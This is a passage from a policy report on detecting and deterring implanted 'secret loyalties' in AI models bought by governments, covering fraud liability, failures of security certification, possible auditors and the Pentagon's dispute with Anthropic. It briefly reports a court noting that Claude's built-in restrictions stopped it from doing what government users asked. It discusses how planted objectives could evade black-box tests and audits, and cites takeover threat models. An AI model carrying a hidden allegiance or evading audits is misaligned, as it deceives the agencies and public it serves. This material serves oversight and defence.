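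Regulators have also used consumer protection law against companies for claims about their AI products. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' records, and advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, and in September 2024 the company agreed to disclose more about the product's accuracy and risks, without paying a fine. Two months later the Federal Trade Commission settled with Evolv, which had advertised that its AI scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. Both cases were about measurable performance, which makes them easier to prove than a case about whom a model serves.

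### A certificate that the model has no hidden objectives

Suppose a vendor signs a statement that its model "contains no hidden objectives". An agency pays $10 million for the model over 24 monthly invoices. Two years later, investigators find that an engineer working for a foreign state had trained the model to favour that state's companies.

Each invoice is a claim for payment, so the first element is easy to prove. The statement also appears to be false, but the government would have to prove this in court. The vendor could argue that the model has an accidental bias, or that "hidden objective" has no settled meaning. Investigators who had the engineer's training files could probably answer both arguments. Their case would be much weaker if they had only odd conversations and the output of an experimental auditing tool.

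The government also has the stronger argument on materiality, since few agencies would knowingly buy a model loyal to another state. But an agency could weaken its case if it depended on the model and kept paying for it after the discovery while looking for a replacement. The vendor would then cite *Escobar* and argue that the loyalty evidently didn't matter much.

The case probably fails to show knowledge, because under *SuperValu* knowledge depends on what the person who signed believed, and that person believed the statement. The engineer knew it was false, and courts sometimes treat an employee's knowledge as the company's. But they are more likely to do so when the employee was doing the company's work and meant to benefit it, and this engineer was working against the company.

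The government would also struggle to prove the company's knowledge by adding together pieces of innocent information held by different employees. One employee might have noticed an unfamiliar file and another a strange answer, without either understanding what it meant. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected this way of proving knowledge in a case against the contractor SAIC, which had certified to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest.

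The government's best argument would be that the vendor was reckless. Experts know that no existing test can rule out a hidden objective, so a vendor that certifies its absence without qualification is certifying something it cannot know. An internal email acknowledging this would help the government a lot. However, any competent lawyer would add "to the best of our knowledge" to the next certificate, and the signatory could then truthfully sign it without running any tests.

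### A certificate of facts the vendor can know

The agency could instead ask the vendor to sign statements like these:

- From 1 March to 30 June, only the 14 accounts on the attached list could change the post-training data, and a second person approved every change.
- The company kept the six checkpoints listed here, with these hashes.
- The company ran the five listed tests on the model with this hash, and has attached all the results, including the failures.

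Suppose investigators discover that 40 accounts could change the data and that the engineer used one of the 26 missing from the list. They can prove from the access logs that the first statement was false, without having to define a hidden objective. It is also easier to prove that the signatory knew it was false. The signatory could have read the logs before signing, and an email in which the security team said the list was incomplete might be enough to prove this. Even without such an email, a signatory who never asked for the logs would have to explain why.

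Materiality is the harder element to prove. The vendor will say that the agency wanted a good model and would have paid the same had it known about the extra accounts. The agency can prepare for this argument by stating in the contract that payment depends on the access list, and by refusing to pay vendors whose lists are wrong. The contract wording won't be enough if officials routinely ignore violations. Mondaq's *FAR Overhaul Continues* describes a 2026 contract clause on diversity programmes that could serve as a model for the wording, since it includes terms on materiality under the False Claims Act.

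If the government won, the penalties on 24 invoices would total about $340,000 to $690,000. The damages are less predictable. A court that considered the model worthless could triple the full $10 million, but the vendor would argue that the agency had received two years of useful work and had lost much less.

All three statements could also be true. The engineer might have used one of the 14 authorised accounts, and a colleague might have approved a poisoned file without realising it. The vendor would then owe nothing under the Act, which seems fair if it did everything it promised. The agency would at least have a short list of accounts to investigate and some checkpoints to compare with the finished model, neither of which it would have had with the original certificate.

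A vendor's duty does not end when it signs, because each later invoice is a new claim. If an employee reports a suspected implanted loyalty and managers keep billing the agency based on a certificate they now believe is false, the company has the knowledge it lacked when it signed. Employees should make such reports in writing.

### What the GSA clause makes vendors pay for

A contract can also make a vendor pay without proof that it knew its assurance was false. Under an ordinary warranty, a seller who promises that a product has some quality is liable if the product lacks it, even if the seller was honest. A vendor could warrant that its model has no implanted allegiance and agree to refund the price if anyone proves otherwise. The agency would then be compensated even if an engineer had sabotaged the model without the vendor's knowledge, although the vendor would probably charge more to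 cover a risk it cannot measure.

GSA's final clause mostly requires contractors to make reasonable and best efforts. A contractor that did so, and kept its subcontractors' attestations on file, would have a good defence even if it delivered a disloyal model.

The 72-hour deadline for reporting a material violation is most useful after someone discovers a problem, because a company that misses the deadline commits a further violation that is easy to prove. The duty to report does little to uncover a loyalty that nobody at the contractor suspects. Vendors cannot use their standard terms of service to avoid these duties, because the clause takes precedence over conflicting commercial agreements, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* points out.

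If the government terminates an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor may have to pay the cost of taking the system out of use. According to Will, GSA capped this liability at 25% of the affected task or delivery order. On a $4 million order, the contractor would owe at most $1 million. If removing the model from an agency's benefits system cost $3 million, taxpayers would pay the other $2 million. The cap applies only to these removal costs, so it would not limit damages for fraud.

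According to Crowell & Moring, GSA's June draft also required the government to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating the contract for cause. This is reasonable for a badly configured filter. But if officials suspected the company's leadership of planting a loyalty, a notice would warn the suspects and give them time to destroy evidence. Officials would do better to copy the logs first, then use the government's separate right to suspend the model at any time.

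Contractors complain that terms like these hold them responsible for models they did not train. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA for a safe harbour that would protect contractors from liability if they failed to comply because the developer refused to change its standard terms, disclose proprietary information or otherwise cooperate.

The complaint is fair, and an integrator that honestly passed on a developer's false statement would probably be safe from the False Claims Act anyway. But under the proposed safe harbour, a developer could refuse to answer questions about its training, the integrator would be excused, and the agency would have nobody to hold responsible under the contract. It would be better for each company to sign for what it controls. The integrator would state who could edit the system prompt, the routing rules and the tools, and the developer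 would do the same for the training data and weights. If the developer lied and the integrator relied on the lie to bill the government, the developer might have caused a false claim.

### Who would be deterred?

The False Claims Act has no effect on an outsider who poisons web pages, because that person signs no assurance and may live in a country that will not extradite them. The Act can only encourage the vendor to describe its defences truthfully, which may lead the vendor to improve them.

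An engineer who sabotages a model alone doesn't sign the certificate, and the company would pay any damages, so criminal prosecution is a much stronger deterrent for the engineer. The certificate still has some indirect effect, because executives who must sign a list of everyone with access to the training data have a reason to keep it short. A shorter list means fewer potential saboteurs and makes each one easier to trace.

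Leaders who order a secret loyalty know that their certificate is false, so the government would have a strong case if it could find a document or a witness. Whether this would deter them depends on what they hope to gain. An executive who wants a government chatbot to recommend the company's other products might earn a few million dollars that way, and triple damages on a large contract could easily exceed that. If a colleague threatened to report the scheme, the executive would have little reason to take the risk.

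The Act's penalties are less of a deterrent to leaders who want lasting influence over a government or its armed forces. Triple damages on the full price of a $200 million contract would be $600 million. The largest jury verdict in the Act's history, against the drug company Janssen, was $1.64 billion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). A very large AI company could survive paying either sum. People attempting the kind of takeover that Forethought describes would also expect to control the prosecutors afterwards. As long as they still need employees to carry out the plan, they have more to fear from an employee who reports it before the model is in use.

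The Act gives the least protection against a disloyal official, because the government controls its own claims. If a whistleblower alleged that a vendor had made its model loyal to a cabinet secretary, the sealed complaint would go to a Justice Department whose head serves in the same cabinet. The department could decline to take over the case and later ask a court to dismiss it, as it did with Jackson's. The court would have to offer the whistleblower a hearing, but the government has wide discretion to end such suits.

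An official could also use the Act to put pressure on an honest vendor. In April 2026 IBM denied liability but agreed to pay about $17 million in the first major settlement of a Justice Department initiative that applies the Act to alleged discrimination, including through diversity programmes. If a vendor had certified that its model was free of ideological bias, an official who disliked the model's answers could threaten to treat the certificate as fraud. Even a weak threat might persuade the vendor to change the model. The official would have much less to dispute if the certificate listed accounts, checkpoints and test results.

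## How often did certified security products hide serious flaws?

A government can have an independent laboratory test a product instead of relying on the vendor's signature. Governments have bought firewalls, smart cards and encryption products this way for decades, mostly under two schemes, Common Criteria and FIPS 140. Serious flaws have survived both schemes, some for more than ten years, and somebody may have planted one of them.

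### How Common Criteria works

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of computer products. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience at a testing laboratory to explain how an evaluation proceeds:

1. The vendor writes a security target, which lists the product's security claims and draws a boundary around the parts to be tested.
2. The vendor often bases these claims on a protection profile, a ready-made list of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls.
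3. A licensed laboratory sets up the product by following the vendor's manual, tests each claim, looks up publicly known flaws and tries to exploit them.
4. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.
5. Other governments accept the certificate. More than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, up to an agreed limit.

Many countries grade evaluations from 1 to 7 by how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. The United States has dropped these assurance levels and instead requires a product to match its protection profile exactly. In these evaluations, the laboratory assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, who would be far less capable than a foreign intelligence service.

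*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) notes that the laboratories are private companies. The vendor chooses and pays the one that tests its product. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) call this a conflict of interest, because it gives the laboratory a reason to pass products that should fail.

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, and the laboratory does not test anything outside that scope. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could never connect a device to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably never tested that connection.

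### How FIPS 140 works

FIPS 140 is a narrower US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. NIST runs the validation scheme with a Canadian agency and regards unvalidated cryptography as no protection.

A laboratory gives each encryption algorithm a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the correct answers. It also tests the whole module against one of four security levels and sends a report to NIST, which reviews it before validating the module.

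Version 3 of the standard is replacing version 2 and, according to the security company Encryption Consulting, adds tests at the higher levels for attacks that measure a device from outside, for example by recording its power use. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use version 2 modules in new systems. The certificates would then move to a historical list. Allison writes in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that the old modules keep running but that federal agencies "should not include" them in new purchases. A product can therefore lose its active certificate even if nobody has found a flaw in it.

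### Dual_EC: a weakness in the standard itself

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating them, and one of its approved methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. Whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007.

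A vendor could choose its own constants for Dual_EC, but it had to use NIST's to have the method validated under FIPS 140. A laboratory that did its work perfectly would therefore have confirmed that the product contained the suspected back door. Testing also missed a bug that stopped Dual_EC from working in the validated version of OpenSSL, a widely used piece of software.

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion, but nobody has proved that the NSA kept the secret number. Tom's Hardware's *Juniper Backdoor Only Possible Because Of NSA's Own 'Dual EC' Backdoor* reports that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to adopt the method. NIST removed Dual_EC from its draft standard in 2014, about eight years after approving it and seven years after the public warning.

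Someone else later exploited the same weakness in firewalls made by Juniper Networks, an American company. Juniper's NetScreen firewalls used Dual_EC with a constant of the company's own. In 2012 intruders replaced that constant with another, which would have let them decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls. Maskiewicz's *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* describes how they later added a back door to the password check too. Juniper found the unauthorised code and announced it in December 2015, about three years after the constant changed.

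Juniper had considered its design safe because the output of Dual_EC was only supposed to feed a second, approved generator. CIO reports that an independent researcher, Willem Pinckaers, noticed a coding error in that step that made the firewalls send out Dual_EC's output directly. The firewalls' FIPS validation listed the second generator, but an algorithm test can show only that a generator calculates correctly, not that the finished product uses it. The validation did not depend on Dual_EC, so it remained in force after NIST withdrew that method.

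Dual_EC is the only one of the four cases where anyone suspects a deliberate implant, and the suspect is an agency of the government that issued the certificates. An official could try something similar with AI. If the government required every certified model to include a particular safety filter or training dataset, whoever wrote that requirement could plant an allegiance in all of them, and the laboratories would reject any vendor that left out the filter or dataset.

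### The USB drives: a flaw outside the certified boundary

In January 2010 the German security company SySS showed how to open encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password, even though the drives had FIPS 140-2 Level 2 validation. A program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive the same unlocking message every time, so an attacker only had to send that message. The drives had presumably been vulnerable since they went on sale.

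Kingston recalled its drives, and the other two companies issued updates. NIST initially thought the fault lay in the program on the computer, not in the module it had validated. On that view, there was no reason to revoke the certificates, even though anyone who found a lost drive could read its files.

Similarly, a certificate for the module that encrypts an agency's conversations with an AI would leave the model itself outside the boundary.

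### ROCA: a flaw the laboratories did not test for

The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, passports and computers. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) showed that Infineon's software built its private keys from prime numbers with a recognisable pattern, so an attacker could calculate a private key from the public one. The flaw had been in certified products since at least 2012. Some had FIPS 140-2 validation, and some had Common Criteria certificates at level 5 with additional requirements.

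The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) counts 800,000 Estonian identity cards among at least a billion affected chips. Estonians use these cards to sign documents and vote online. Neither the vendors nor the official warning systems alerted the government, which learned of the problem from the researchers shortly before municipal elections. A former Estonian president, quoted in IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*, claimed that Infineon had known about the problem since February 2017.

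An Austrian organisation had sent a warning to all EU countries in June, but it named two other products. Janovsky and colleagues later used public certificates to trace the chips in those products and found more than 100 certificates that mentioned the chips. The Estonian card's certificate was not among them, because the card ran the same faulty software on a different chip. A buyer would have needed to search for the software. An agency faces the same problem when several AI products contain one compromised model under different names.

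Estonia suspended the digital certificates on its citizens' cards and let people renew them online. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had certified the security of one of the affected chip designs in 2012. It issued the last of five security certificates for that design in 2020, presumably after Infineon had corrected the key generator.

### EUCLEAK: a flaw that survived about 80 evaluations

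That chip design had another flaw, which the laboratories still had not found in 2020. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the time an Infineon chip took to complete one step of a digital signature depended on secret numbers, so an attacker who measured the chip's electromagnetic signals could copy its key. Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites.

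By Roche's count, the flaw had existed for 14 years and survived about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Laboratories had given the chips the highest or second-highest of five ratings for resistance to attack. The same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product, so the evaluations were not independent, and repeating one probably adds much less assurance than the number of certificates suggests. If they had been independent, 80 misses in a row would suggest that each had less than a 4% chance of finding the flaw.

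Roche worked on the problem on and off for about two years and at one point abandoned it. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. He did not have the source code, which evaluators can read. He later declined Infineon's offer to check a corrected chip because he thought the official laboratory could do this better with access to the code.

The practical danger was limited because an attacker needed to have the device for a few minutes and open its case. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys. BSI told heise online (*Yubikey cloning attack*) that German identity cards and passports were safe because none combined Infineon's chips with Infineon's cryptographic software.

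Infineon wrote a correction, and BSI certified the new versions. BSI (2024) describes one of them as including "optimizations and bugfixes", from which a buyer would not learn that the old version could leak its keys. By March 2025, Roche's follow-up talk, *EUCLEAK* (2025), listed 12 new certificates for Infineon chips. Roche knew of no corrected software for the oldest family, which includes the chip in the YubiKey. YubiKey's maker switched to its own software in May 2024, but owners cannot update the devices they already have.

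Some flaws are also too rare to appear in a small sample. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards: Coppersmith in the Wild* (Bernstein, Chang and colleagues, 2013) studied about three million digital certificates from Taiwan's citizen smart cards, which were certified under both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria. Some cards had generated poorly randomised keys, and the team recovered 184 secret keys, about one for every 16,000 certificates. A laboratory that generated 100 keys on randomly chosen cards would have had less than a 1% chance of producing a key this weak.

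### What the laboratories do catch

The best-known flaws are the ones the laboratories missed, because when a laboratory finds a flaw before approval, the vendor usually fixes it and the public never learns about it.

In the early 2000s, NIST reported that its laboratories had found security flaws in 80 of 164 cryptographic modules (49%) and documentation errors in 158. They also found security flaws in 88 of 332 tested algorithms. These figures are old and combine trivial faults with dangerous ones, but they suggest that many vendors would have sold faulty encryption if nobody had checked it.

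Patel says evaluators can find, for example, that only nine of a product's 12 claimed encryption options work in the laboratory, or that a device accepts a forged identity certificate it should reject. Patel also thinks the search for known flaws is reliable if the vendor provides an honest list of the product's components. All these checks compare the product with something already written down, such as a claim or a published flaw.

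More demanding evaluations may also help. Janovsky and colleagues found that products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe flaws, with a correlation of −0.28 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation between severity and the depth of the laboratory's search for vulnerabilities was −0.34. The number of flaws hardly varied with the assurance level. The laboratories' work may explain the difference in severity, but companies that pay for a higher level may also build better products in the first place.

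### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

We can't calculate how often certification fails from four failures. We would need to divide the number of certified products with serious flaws, including flaws nobody has found, by the total number of certified products. The result would depend heavily on which products we included.

Janovsky and colleagues compared 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. Their program found at least one known flaw for 362 of them, but it could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database.

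| Products with flaws | Out of | Share | Why it is not the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 362 | All 5,356 certificates | 7% | The program could not check most of the products |
| 362 | The 684 certificates it matched | 53% | A product often enters the database because someone has found a flaw in it |
| 80 | The 164 modules in NIST's count | 49% | The laboratories found these flaws, so they are successes |

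The first two rows also include some mistakes. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 11% of the program's matches were wrong, and some of the flaws were in parts of a product that the certification didn't cover. But smart card companies seldom report flaws to the database, so it contained only two distinct flaws for that category.

Of the known flaws in certified products, 59% became public after certification, so a laboratory could have caught them only by discovering them itself. The other 41% were public before certification. Vendors may have already fixed some of these without the public documents mentioning it, but not all of them had been fixed by then. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three such flaws.

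None of these figures measures how well a laboratory would detect a deliberate implant. Most vendors in the data wanted the laboratory to find their mistakes, or at least had not designed the product to hide them. Only one of the four cases involved a suspected implant, which is too few to estimate any rate.

### Why a model is harder to certify

In all four cases, investigators could eventually explain exactly what had gone wrong. A drive should not open without the right password, and the time needed for a signature should not reveal the key. Pinckaers could find the error by reading Juniper's code. An AI model has no complete written specification of whom it should serve in every situation, and no readable code that shows whom it does serve.

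Patel describes an evaluation as comparing documents with a device, and doubts that this works for machine learning. A laboratory can test 12 encryption options one at a time, but a model's behaviour is not a list of options and can change whenever its weights do. Patel finds it unclear what security to require even of a classifier, a much simpler kind of AI that sorts things into categories.

A vendor could try to fill the gap by stating in its security target that the model favours no company, politician or state. But a laboratory that tested this claim by questioning the model would have the same problem as Lamerton and Roger's auditors, who found nothing unless they knew the politician's name. Testing the model against its developer's published guidelines would not help much either, because a model with a secret loyalty could follow them in every conversation the laboratory tried.

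Common Criteria tests are also public, and Patel encourages vendors to run them before the laboratory does. This is an inexpensive way for an honest vendor to find mistakes, but tests of an AI's loyalty have to stay secret from its vendor.

Laboratories could still usefully test the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that checks the hash of the weights and the system that controls who can edit the training data, because both have a specification and readable code. Certifying these parts would make it harder for a lone engineer to tamper with an approved model unnoticed. The certificate should state prominently that the laboratory did not test the model's loyalties, because agencies may otherwise trust the whole product, as the owners of those USB drives did.

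## Which government bodies could audit these models, and who would check the government itself?

A certification laboratory checks whether a product matches its documentation, so an agency that wants to know whether a model has an implanted allegiance needs a different kind of auditor. That auditor would need access to the model's weights and training data, tests the vendor has never seen, and staff with security clearances. Some government bodies meet some of these requirements, but most of the American ones answer to the same president as the agencies that buy the models.

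### Six candidates

| Body | Answers to | Resources | What it has publicly examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The Commerce Department | $10 million a year | The behaviour of leading models, including Chinese models it ran from their weights |
| The National Security Agency's AI Security Center | The Defense Department | Secret | No models, though it has published security guidance |
| The Defense Department's testing offices | The Defense Secretary | 46 staff in the main oversight office after cuts in 2025 | Models' answers before officials use them |
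| The Energy Department's laboratories | The Energy Secretary | 17 laboratories, with some of the world's fastest computers | Whether models would help someone build a nuclear weapon |
| The Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | About 3,500 staff and $812 million a year | How agencies use AI, but not the models themselves |
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | British ministers | About $80 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | The behaviour of leading models, and the internals of test models |

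CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to an official model auditor. When it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it did not look for hidden objectives. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre hired a director in April 2026 who was gone within days. The next one, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, became acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI".

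The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry, while others expect the connection to bring more money. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself make it independent of the president.

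Unlike the other candidates, the NSA has intelligence about who might want to corrupt an American model. Auditors could use it to choose which principals to test for. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the agency has audited a model in secret.

The best public description of the Defense Department's tests comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit by Anthropic. According to the order, the department and outside cloud companies test each new version of Anthropic's Claude before officials may use it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with what people wrote. These are black-box tests, and a model with a narrow loyalty could easily pass them.

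The Energy Department's laboratories have the computers and secure buildings for a white-box audit. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Claude since 2024 for dangerous nuclear knowledge, but a model could pass such tests and still have a secret loyalty.

AISI has the strongest published record on hidden behaviour, including its 2025 auditing game. But it examines commercial models only with the developer's consent, and it would need the US government's permission to examine one on a classified American network.

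None of the six has publicly reported inspecting a closed model's training data or searching a model on sale to a government for a planted loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne propose attack exercises in which teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the developers' systems, while private security firms would try to poison the developers' models.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain once set up a permanent audit centre for a supplier it did not fully trust, the Chinese company Huawei. BT, the former state telephone company, chose Huawei equipment in 2005. In 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government.

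Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who needed British security clearances. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself, and the government created an oversight board the following year. A senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The other members came from government departments and British phone companies. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was working independently of Huawei's headquarters.

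The centre's analysts could read Huawei's source code, which few customers of any company can do. But phone networks run a program compiled from the source code, so the analysts had to compile the code themselves and check that the result matched the program in the network. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that they struggled to do this. In its 2019 report, the oversight board warned that until Huawei fixed the problem, nobody could be confident that the code the analysts had read was the code British networks were running. An AI auditor who has read a vendor's training data faces the same problem in confirming that the delivered weights were trained on that data.

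In 2018 the board reported that it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control. It repeated this in 2019 and said Huawei had made no material progress on the faults from the year before. In the software for one type of mobile base station, the analysts found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, the encryption software. Old copies often contain publicly known flaws. The government's cyber security experts blamed poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

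Huawei promised to spend $2 billion improving its software. In July 2020, before Huawei had satisfied the board, the government banned new purchases of the company's 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered phone companies to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions that would force Huawei to change its chips, which British experts thought would make the equipment even harder to check.

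A government could copy much of Britain's system for inspecting Huawei equipment. The vendor would pay for the audit but, unlike a certification laboratory's customers, could not switch to a more lenient auditor. The British oversight board published unwelcome conclusions even though a Huawei executive sat on it. But after ten years of access to Huawei's source code, the board could give only limited assurance, and auditors cannot read a model's weights as they can read source code. The British government also had strong reason to look for a loyalty to China. Because a government official chaired the board, it would have been a poor check on a minister who wanted the equipment to serve them personally.

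### Would an agency look for a loyalty to its own leaders?

In *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, expects CAISI, the NSA and military testers to look for models that favour a developer or a foreign state, because such a model would harm the government they work for. It argues that they have no such incentive to look for a model that favours the president or another senior executive branch official, yet every American body now in a position to evaluate leading models belongs to that branch.

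The executive branch also has much influence over AI companies. It awards their contracts, enforces competition law against them, and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, licenses exports of the chips used in training. The foundation points out that officials would not need to give an explicit order, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what its officials want.

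This is why the foundation calls evaluation "dual-use". Suppose officials test a model, tell the developer that its answers about the president are biased, and test it again after retraining. The developer wants the contract, so it keeps adjusting the model until the complaints stop. Each step looks like quality control, but the final model may favour the president even though nobody asked for that. If the tests and results are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials removed a bias or added one. Some of this work already happens out of public view. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the safety measures under discussion in August were secret.

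The foundation gives no example of an official planting a loyalty in a model. Its main historical example concerns social media. During the pandemic, the Biden White House pressed platforms to remove posts it considered misinformation, and two lower courts thought this probably amounted to unconstitutional coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed those rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it never decided whether the pressure was lawful.

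### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 is more recent evidence of what officials can do to an AI company that refuses them. The Defense Department was using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

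The department held that the president and military leaders, not a company, decide how the armed forces operate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions. Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's authority and had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

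On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

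Agencies complied with the president's order within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, one of the few bodies equipped to audit Anthropic's models, told its teams to pause work that used them.

The department's written justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable it during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access or alter a model once the department had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model but said the difference was trust.

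That worry has some basis, because a vendor in a bitter dispute might have a motive to plant a hidden objective. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the department's records contained no explanation of why its own tests would miss a hidden bias, or of how Anthropic could technically create a backdoor. Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that distrusted the model could simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

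Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, the dispute led to cases in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

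On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the second law, by two votes to one. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

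The two judges in the majority held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this treats openly stated contract terms like sabotage. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion by deception. The majority's reading would help against an implanted allegiance, because the government could remove a suspect model without proving who had planted the loyalty or why, but it also lets officials give a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms the same label as a saboteur.

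Meanwhile the department was replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael estimated about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. Michael said the department had been wrong to rely on a single model and now wanted several. Forethought recommends using several as a defence against a disloyal supplier. But a department with several suppliers can drop any one of them more easily, which gives its officials more leverage over each.

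None of this shows that an official wanted a secret loyalty. The department made its demand openly, and Anthropic was able to refuse and sue. Still, a developer quietly asked to alter its model would know what refusing might cost. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and Hegseth had told the company that other vendors never raised its concerns.

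### An evaluator that answers to Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic, wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch. It could be part of GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, or a new body with similar protection. The law would entitle it to test the models agencies use and the commercial versions most offices rely on. The evaluator would search for loyalties to anyone in the executive branch, report to Congress and publish what it could.

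The Government Accountability Office (GAO) currently lacks the expertise to audit these models. Most of its staff examine programmes and budgets, and few could study a model's activations. But the UK's AI Security Institute built a technical team of more than 100 people within a few years, on a budget about a tenth the size of GAO's. Congress could fund a similar team at GAO, though GAO would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

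Access to classified systems is a more serious difficulty. GAO's staff can hold security clearances, and the office already reviews secret weapons programmes. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. An official who wanted to hide a model with an implanted allegiance could try to have its use designated that way. Congress could therefore give the evaluator a separate right to inspect any model an agency uses, including its system prompt and any extra training. The evaluator would not need to read the intelligence reports that officials had entered into the model.

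Partisan pressure could also damage a body that depends on Congress for money. In 1995, after a change of majority, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, although Congress did not adopt the cut. The 15-year term of GAO's head offers some protection. The law could also require the evaluator to give its results to both parties at the same time, so that if the president's party controlled Congress, the minority could at least publish an unclassified warning.

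The GAO evaluator could also shape models, because developers would want to pass its tests. It would have less power over models than the executive, since it would not award contracts or grant export licences. It probably could not ban a model either. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove, such as the head of GAO, may not carry out the laws. GAO would therefore have to persuade Congress, a court or the public to act on its reports.

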